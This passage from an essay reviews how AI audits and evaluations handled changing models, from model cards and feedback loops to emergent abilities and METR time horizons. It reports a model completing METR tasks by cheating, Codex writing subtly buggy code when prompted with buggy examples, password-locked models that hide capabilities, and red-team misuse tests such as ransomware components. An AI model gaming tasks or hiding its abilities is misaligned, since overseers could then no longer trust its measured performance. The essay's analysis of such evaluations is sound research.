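Two parts of the card are relevant to the criticism. The first records the model's date, its version and how it differs from earlier versions. Mitchell and colleagues wanted this so that people could tell whether they had the latest version and which version had a known fault. Recording the version is useful only if the model may change.

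In the second part, on intended use, the developer lists the uses and users it had in mind, then the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from the warning labels on food and toys. Their example card for a smile detector describes it as suitable for fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, and unsuitable for judging people's emotions. The list anticipates misuse, but only misuse that the developer can think of. The form has no place to record that anyone looked for other things the model could do.

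In their other example, Mitchell and colleagues compared the first and fifth versions of the classifier in Perspective API. This service estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They tested both versions on the same artificial sentences, swapping in different words for groups of people, and measured how well each version separated toxic sentences from harmless ones for each word. The first version did badly with "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and the fifth did much better. They concluded that models can change drastically and that developers should update the model card with every release.

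This is the best evidence against the first claim, because it comes from a document meant for use at release, where one would most expect a static view. It also sets a trigger for new testing, which SMACTR does not. The trigger is a change to the model, so a developer who follows the rule has no reason to test again when the model stays the same but people start writing different comments.

### Research on systems that change their surroundings

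Fairness researchers were studying that gap by 2017. A model can become wrong or harmful even when its weights stay the same if the people it describes change, sometimes because of the model itself. Raji and colleagues listed harmful feedback loops among the dangers internal auditors should anticipate, and cited work on software used to decide where police patrol.

That work was *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, which Danielle Ensign and four colleagues released in 2017. The software they had in mind learns from records of past crime, and officers are more likely to record a crime in a place they have been sent to. In a simple version of the problem, a city has two neighbourhoods, A and B. Let p be A's share of the recorded crimes, and let the software send each patrol to A with probability p. Let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. A's expected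 share of the newly recorded crimes is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, so that a = b, this reduces to p. Suppose older policing habits had left 60% of the records in A. Patrols will on average keep finding 60% of the crime there, and the new data will appear to confirm the old, although the true split is even. If patrols instead have an 11% chance of finding a crime in A and a 10% chance in B, A's expected share of the new records is 62%. The software then sends more patrols to A, which raises its share again. In the long run, nearly every patrol goes to A because of a difference of one percentage point.

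Ensign and colleagues proposed correcting for this by discarding some of the discoveries from places that the police visit often. If the software keeps a crime found in A with probability 1 − p, and one found in B with probability p, the new records arrive in the proportion p(1 − p)a to p(1 − p)b. The p(1 − p) factors cancel, leaving a to b, the ratio the software was meant to learn. With the figures above, A would get 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues also found that crimes reported by residents without a patrol weaken the loop but do not remove it.

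An auditor who compared this software's predictions with the next month's arrests would have rated it highly. The feedback loop is therefore an argument against snapshot audits, and it came from within the fairness field.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, published in 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues asked what happens to people after a decision that meets a standard of fairness. They used lending as their main case. Suppose that a borrower who repays a loan gains 75 points of credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. For a person whose chance of repaying is r, the expected change is

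75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150

This is positive only when r is above two thirds. Suppose the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at r = 80%. A bank that cares only about profit will lend only to applicants above that cut-off, and its borrowers' scores will rise on average. A rule that requires it to approve the same share of applicants from every group could lower the cut-off for one group to 60%, for example. Borrowers at that cut-off lose 15 points on average. If there are enough of them, the rule lowers the average score of the group it was supposed to help.

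In Liu and colleagues' model, the same fairness rule could help a group, leave it unchanged or harm it, depending on the cut-offs. A test on the day of the decision would not distinguish these outcomes. The model covered a single round of lending. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google used simulations to extend it to many rounds.

The most general treatment came the same year. In *Performative Prediction*, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues considered any prediction that influences the thing it predicts. A bank that thinks a customer likely to default may charge a higher rate of interest, which makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, the developer chooses the model's weights, θ, to make the average error as small as possible on data from a fixed source, D. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the weights and wrote it as D(θ).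 If ℓ measures the error on one case z, a developer who keeps retraining on fresh data follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

Each retraining produces the model that best fits the data generated under the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining eventually settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the weights, γ measures how sharply the error function curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. If people react more strongly than this, retraining may never settle.

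A model at the settling point is the best available for the data its own predictions help produce. A snapshot audit of its accuracy might find nothing wrong, even if some of that accuracy came from customers who defaulted because the bank had predicted they would.

These papers are evidence against the idea that fairness researchers thought a model could be tested once and then trusted. But the changes they studied were in crime records, credit scores and customers' behaviour. The patrol software always predicts crime, and the bank's model always predicts repayment. Even Perdomo and colleagues, who replace the model at every step, use the same error function ℓ throughout. An ability that nobody planned for would appear on a different task, with a different measure of error, and their equations have no term for it.

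## Did anyone test for dangerous capabilities before 2022?

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI tested three of its language models, programs that continue a piece of text, for bias and for ways people might use them to do harm. Unlike the auditors of a face classifier, OpenAI could not list every possible mistake in advance, because none of the models had a single task.

### The staged release of GPT-2

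OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and found that the model could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model because people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It published a much smaller version and urged governments to consider measuring how the capabilities of such systems progressed.

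In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions (ones with more weights) and watch what people did with each.

| Released | Weights | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last GPT-2 release to 5 November. The release schedule was based on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. OpenAI judged the May version riskier than the February version but much less risky than the full model.

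Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed what it wrote. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects a human and a model working together.

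A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. The researchers were doing elicitation three years before critics faulted auditors for lacking the idea. They wanted to know what a determined extremist could get out of the model, which they could not have learned from its ordinary output.

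OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company had earlier estimated that a detector in real use might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The gap matters because most text online comes from people. If 1% of a million posts are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones.

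The work on bias was more limited. The University of Oregon developed tests for it, and OpenAI ran its own for gender, race and religion. OpenAI reported its findings in a model card that followed Mitchell and colleagues' template, and conceded that its tests were not comprehensive.

Cornell later asked people to score the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The averages were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. A measured ability therefore influenced a decision about release, which is much of what a capability evaluation is for. But OpenAI was comparing each model with the one before, and a company using that test could release a long series of models, each producing slightly more credible text than the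 last, without ever finding a reason to stop. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, might change its plans, but it did not say what finding would be bad enough to do so.

OpenAI arguably overstated the danger of GPT-2 itself. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

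OpenAI defended the staged release mainly as practice. From the start it had called the decision an experiment and admitted to being unsure about it. Other groups had published larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give developers of more powerful models one complete example to learn from. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its report on the release that the stages and the research partnerships were worth repeating. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had similarly held back the large versions of Grover, a model like GPT-2. These are reasonable grounds for the procedure, but they are not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see every threat, so the absence of known misuse does not quite show that the model was safe.

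### What OpenAI checked in GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, discussed misuse and then bias.

For misuse, the researchers mostly studied the people who might want to use the model. They monitored online forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and found much talk of misuse after GPT-2 came out but no successful use. Professional threat analysts said they had noticed no change in the operations of state-backed groups. Reliability seemed to be the obstacle. A disinformation bot that writes coherent text 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. The researchers concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not immediate, though large gains in reliability could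 change that.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, measured one worrying ability. Readers found it hard to tell several paragraphs of the model's writing from a human's. The paper called this "a concerning milestone" but attached no consequence to reaching it.

The bias tests were more numerical. The researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability that it would continue with a male or a female word. The model favored a male word for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. The average of log(P(female)/P(male)) across all the occupations was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, a male word was typically about three times as likely as a female one. When the word "competent" was added, as in "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, which by the same calculation makes a male word about eight and a half times as likely.

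They also compared models of different sizes. In text about race, words near "Black" had the most negative tone in five of seven models, and the differences between races were slightly smaller in the larger models. The researchers plainly did not think that a result for one model would hold for the next, but they were still measuring a bias they already had in mind.

### Codex and the idea of hidden ability

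In 2021 OpenAI trained Codex, a descendant of GPT-3, on public computer code. The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, includes a hazard analysis, a method safety engineers use to find what could make a system cause harm. The analysis covers users' over-reliance on the model, bias, security, jobs, energy use, law and misalignment, which here means that a model can do what the user wants but does something else.

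To test for misalignment, the researchers had to separate what a model does from what it can do. They counted a model as capable of a task if somebody could get it to do the task through better prompting, further training on a fairly small amount of data, or another technique that draws on ability already in the model. This is nearly the modern definition of elicitation.

Their experiment shows why the distinction matters. They wrote solutions containing subtle bugs for 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap was wider for larger models. An auditor who had tested Codex only with buggy examples would have underrated it, especially the largest version.

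The results also depended on the number of attempts. The largest version solved 28.8% of a standard set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 72.3% with a hundred.

The researchers tried to get Codex to help with cybercrime. It struggled to write code for breaking into a database through its input fields, but easily wrote a program that encrypts every file in a folder, a component of ransomware. It was worse than even rudimentary automatic checkers at finding security flaws, and no better than an ordinary language model at writing phishing messages. The researchers concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", and expected that stronger models would need further study. Later models have performed far better on these tasks.

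These tests fully qualify as tests of dangerous capabilities, but they were loose. The researchers gave no success rates for the malware attempts and described no further training to make Codex better at writing malware, although their own definition of capability would have justified it. They also put no number on "materially", so a reader cannot tell how much help to a criminal would have been too much.

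Neither the GPT-3 paper's discussion of misuse nor the Codex hazard analysis set a level of ability that would have stopped a release. For Codex, the researchers recommended safeguards during use, such as monitoring for abuse and limiting how many requests a user could send.

The same hazard analysis included something like a bias audit. When the researchers gave Codex the start of a function for classifying people by race, many of its completions used only a few categories, and several used just "white", "black" and "none".

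The next year, OpenAI's method became a separate paper, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). It proposed judging a model by how complex a set of instructions the model could understand and carry out, relative to human ability. This gives a scale on which someone could set a limit. Raji and colleagues' internal audit also borrowed from safety engineering, but it had no such scale for what a product could do.

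### Two warnings about large models

Outside OpenAI, the best-known warning of 2021 came from people close to the bias audits. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of Gender Shades, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and two others. They questioned whether developers should keep building larger language models.

They argued in part that text from the internet over-represents the people who post most. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links shared on Reddit, and Bender and colleagues cited a survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men. They added that developers were collecting more text than anyone could document. They also objected to the energy and money used in training, since the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit from the models.

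"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument about trust. It argues that a language model strings words together according to how they have occurred together before, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. Fluent mistakes can therefore do damage. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into a call to attack. It also predicts that extremists will use fluent text for recruitment.

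All of this can happen without a model gaining any new ability. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to weigh the costs before training a model and to choose its data carefully, but they proposed no tests of its capabilities. Anyone who relied on their comparison of language models to parrots to predict what larger models could do would have guessed far too low, though their objections about data and cost don't depend on that comparison.

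Bender and colleagues warned of "value-lock", in which a model trained on old text keeps repeating older attitudes while social movements change how people think and speak. This bears directly on the static-artifact assumption, because they understood that a trained model stays the same and counted this as one of its dangers.

The second warning came in August 2021 from more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They identified emergence as one of its two defining features, meaning that the system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Their main example was GPT-3's ability to take up a new task from a description in the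 prompt, which OpenAI had neither trained for nor anticipated. This definition of emergence is looser than the one in a 2022 paper on emergent abilities, which requires a comparison with smaller models.

The other feature was homogenisation, the tendency of many products to depend on the same few models. The combination is a problem because nobody knows everything the shared model can do, and every product built on it inherits its flaws. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked a clear understanding of what these models "are even capable of".

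They also separated biases within the model from the harms people suffer when they use a particular product, because a foundation model has no specified purpose until somebody adapts it. They cited Raji and Buolamwini's repeat of Gender Shades as an example of the kind of audit that brings about change, but warned that the new models' size and limited access would cause problems for existing audit methods. They suggested looking for regular patterns in how bias changes with model size, so that systematic studies of small models could guide the choice of training data for large ones. So by the summer of 2021, fairness researchers had already published much of what critics say they missed about general-purpose models.

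### How much had reached the auditors

Before 2022, most discussion of testing for dangerous capabilities took the form of open questions. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (February 2021) asks how to find the limits of what such models can do, and which tests could qualify a model "as being safe or unsafe for use in particular contexts". *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (May 2021) relayed similar ideas about GPT-3. It highlighted shared tests for bias, along with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and called for a better understanding of the threats.

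Auditors probably failed to adopt these ideas as much from lack of access as from ignorance. The Middlebury researchers could retrain GPT-2 because OpenAI had given them the model. An outside auditor with only an API usually could not, however well they understood elicitation. The models that most needed such tests were also new, and few of the products auditors examined had general abilities for such tests to find.

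Lack of access is a weaker excuse for the missing threshold, since the auditors could have written one down without any access. But OpenAI had full access to its own models and did not write one down either. The critics' point applies to the whole field in 2021, including developers, and it is unfair to blame only the bias auditors.

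## How do a model's abilities change with scale?

A classifier that labels faces male or female chooses between the same two answers at any size, so a better version makes fewer mistakes at the same task. A larger language model may do tasks that a smaller version could not do at all. This is relevant to the fourth claim, that bias auditors took the task as known in advance, because an auditor with a fixed list of tasks will miss any ability not on it. How much that matters depends partly on whether anyone can predict a larger model's abilities.

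### What scaling laws predict

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and measure its error as a loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50% and 0.11 if p was 90%. The training loss is the average over a very large amount of text.

A scaling law is a formula that relates this average to the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computation spent on training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, when text and computation were not in short supply, the loss fell roughly in proportion to

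N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of weights. Ten times as many weights multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. Laws like this let a developer train several small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

A model's average loss is very weak evidence of how well it does any particular task. Suppose one token in every 10,000 of the training text is the answer to an addition sum, and a larger model learns to add, so its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to nearly 0. The average falls by only about 0.0005, which nobody would notice if it started around 2. The developer could predict the average to within 1% and still have no idea whether the model would be able to add.

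### Abilities that smaller models did not have

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made this gap famous. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that researchers use this definition most. For tasks where the prompt includes a few worked examples, Wei and colleagues gave a more practical definition, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes. Under that definition, an ability is emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random after it.

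Wei and colleagues gathered results for several families of language models and plotted them against the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. Three of their cases show the pattern.

| Task | Models | Training computation at which scores rose | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 3 to 5 × 10²³ | 70 to 280 billion |
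| Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Word in Context is the most awkward task for a tester. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, so a careful tester could have tried every available size, seen no improvement, and wrongly concluded that models of this kind could not do the task. Scale alone also doesn't determine when an ability appears. Google's LaMDA models did not learn the arithmetic until they had 68 billion weights, about five times as many as GPT-3 needed.

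### How a scoring rule can make a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they attributed the apparent suddenness to "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics" and said that linear or continuous metrics showed smooth, predictable change.

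Suppose, for example, that an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the marker gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p¹⁰. If the marker gives credit for each token, the expected score is 10p out of ten.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average tokens right out of ten |
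|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 8.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 9.5 |

The last column rises steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the effect worse. At p = 0.5 the model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it has roughly a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The tester would then report no ability in a model that gets half of every answer right.

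*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point more generally. Suppose an underlying score z grows gradually with scale, and a test reports success only when z is above a cut-off τ. The reported result can go from 0 to 1 as z passes τ, even though z itself doesn't change suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they acknowledged that some real discontinuities could exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

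One reply is that all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A password with nine of its ten characters correct does not open the account, and a program meant to break into a computer usually either works or fails. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* similarly argues that the question is partly about what counts as mastering a task. On this view, Schaeffer and colleagues correctly explained why the curve bends, but the bend still matters to the people the ability affects.

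### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues took up the objection by looking for jumps with continuous measures. They tested checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam. Besides counting right answers, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. With four options, a model that gives each the same probability scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. All three measures began to improve only once the training loss had dropped below a certain point.

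Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. The number of weights is a poor guide to a model's abilities because a small model trained for a long time can reach a lower loss than a large one trained briefly. Developers already track loss during training, so it could also serve as a warning that an ability is about to appear. But they can't learn the loss at which a given ability appears until someone has a model that has reached it.

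Chance also seems to play a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting weights. Some models learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data, others failed, and few fell in between. To test whether strict scoring had caused this split, the researchers scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously. The models still fell into two clusters.

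On this account, scale changes the odds that a model learns a task during training. Suppose that 10% of training runs at one size learn the task, and 60% at a size ten times larger. The average score over many runs rises gradually with size, but a company that trains its largest model only once can't tell from that average whether its model learned the task.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same pattern within a single training run. Its experiments used the public Pythia models, with between 14 million and 410 million weights and ten random starts at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for a task, even though its loss was falling smoothly. A test of one checkpoint could therefore miss an ability that the next checkpoint has.

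There is also a simple mathematical counterexample. Language models pass text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. A model with fewer layers cannot solve it, however its answers are scored. The problem is artificial, though, and few people would worry about a model's ability to solve it.

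*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* is less persuasive on this point. It reports that several continuous statistics of the text that small models wrote, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time. These jumps show that the writing changed suddenly, but not that the models gained a new ability.

A different objection is that scale mostly makes models better at using the examples in a prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. That may well be right for many tasks, but it offers testers little reassurance, because users can still get the model to do the task by writing examples into the prompt.

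Researchers still disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes the suddenness as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right that many of the published jumps are illusions, but too many jumps have now survived their test for all of them to be. Much of the best evidence for real jumps comes from small models and invented tasks, so it is hard to say how often a very large model would gain a dangerous ability without warning.

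### Attempts to predict abilities in advance

If loss is predictable and abilities depend on it, a developer should be able to forecast abilities in two steps. The developer first uses a scaling law to predict loss from computation, then uses earlier models to predict task scores from loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes this method and several others. Some researchers sort tasks into groups and forecast only the groups that behave predictably. Krajewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in controlled training runs, accuracy on tasks often follows a simple power law in computation, so it can be forecast without predicting loss first.

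So the 2022 view that nobody can predict these abilities by extrapolation was too strong for many tasks, but the successful predictions have limits. Controlled runs use one recipe at different sizes, whereas companies change the recipe from one model to the next. *Prescriptive Scaling* also reports large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation. Recent studies attribute these differences to post-training, the further training a company does after the main run, which often brings out abilities the model already had. Scores also look more predictable than they otherwise would when developers train on material that resembles the test.

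The second step of the two-step method has the same weakness as Du and colleagues' tipping points. It needs earlier models whose scores on the task vary with their loss. If every earlier model scored zero, there is no trend to fit a curve to, and a warning would be most useful in those cases.

### Why smooth growth is still a problem for an auditor

An audit can become outdated even if everything Schaeffer and colleagues said is correct. In the ten-token task, a version of a model with p = 0.8 completes 11% of the answers, and the next version, with p = 0.95, completes 60%. Although p didn't change suddenly, a report that called the first version unreliable at the task would badly mislead someone using the second.

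Auditors also often lack the information they need to detect the smooth growth. To see p rise from 0.5 to 0.8, an auditor needs the probability the model gave each token, which a company may not reveal through its API. The auditor also needs to know the correct answer in advance. A sum or an exam question has a known answer, but thousands of different programs might exploit the same security flaw, and there is no universally accepted formula for giving partial credit to an unfinished one.

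Any fixed set of questions also stops being useful as models improve. It can rank models only within a limited range of ability, because those that are too weak all score near zero and those that are strong enough all score near full marks. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast future systems' test scores, because people have not yet written tests hard enough for them.

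A smooth curve for arithmetic also gives nobody a reason to test whether a model can find security flaws, because someone has to think of that task first. The fourth claim therefore does not depend on who is right about emergence. It requires only that models become able to do more things than the auditors listed, which has plainly happened. The claim is a fair criticism of applying a fixed list to a general-purpose model, but it is much less fair to Gender Shades, which examined only the feature of each service that labels a face male or female.

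### How METR measures the length of tasks

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) made the best-known attempt to track models' growing ability on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

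The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. About four people typically try each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

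METR then gives the model tools, such as the ability to run code, and works on a small practice set to get the best out of it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model makes six separate attempts at each task in the main set. METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time in minutes and P is the chance of success, the original formula is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

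where α reflects how able the model is and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At P = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. To find the 80% horizon, set the left side to ln 4, or 1.39, which gives about 26 minutes. The same model can therefore have a two-hour horizon or a half-hour one, depending on how reliable it has to be.

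The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than humans do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance at each two-hour task. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

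GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds, according to an engineer's review of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The estimates below for later models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
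|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR put the doubling time at 131 days counting only models since 2023, and at 89 days counting only those since 2024. At the first rate, an auditor who comes back once a year would find a model that can handle tasks between three and four times as long as last year's could. At the second rate the tasks would be about seven times as long, and at the third about seventeen times.

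Specialists have struggled to keep up with this. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra already thought that guess was much too low. Cotra wrote that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

### The newest figures and their limits

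METR soon began to run out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks in the whole set as lacking a valid human timing.

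Scoring rules can also greatly change results for the most advanced models. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed some tasks by cheating. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

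Outside statisticians who checked the earlier data mostly support the trend but doubt the individual numbers. Nguyen and Fithian found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

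The choice of tasks matters at least as much. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model was the same. METR could not repeat the measurement for some older models because they were no longer available.

These tasks are also tidier than most real work, with complete instructions and a clear standard of success, and METR compares the models with a capable newcomer rather than someone who already knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the estimates from a different index of ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.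 But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found that six recent models all fell short of the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

METR has responded by changing what it tests. In September 2026, it had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before release and used five difficult tasks related to AI research instead of its large set (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published a broader update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially,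 but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. In one task they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

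## Why can one test understate what a model can do?

A face-analysis service like those in Gender Shades takes a photograph and returns one of two labels. A customer cannot give it instructions, tools or more time to reason. A second attempt doesn't help either, because anyone who knows that one label is wrong already knows the other is right. Better lighting or cropping might help a little, but the results on a good set of photographs show nearly everything the service can do at its one task. The fifth claim is that auditors took observed output as the measure of ability, and for a product like this, that practice is sensible.

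A general-purpose model's score depends heavily on how the tester asks and what the tester gives it to work with. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability, would bring it out. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. One good set of results can therefore establish that a model has an ability, but even many bad sets cannot rule out that a better prompt would reveal it.

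The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It warns that too little effort at elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and that fitting elicitation too closely to the test can also give a misleading result.

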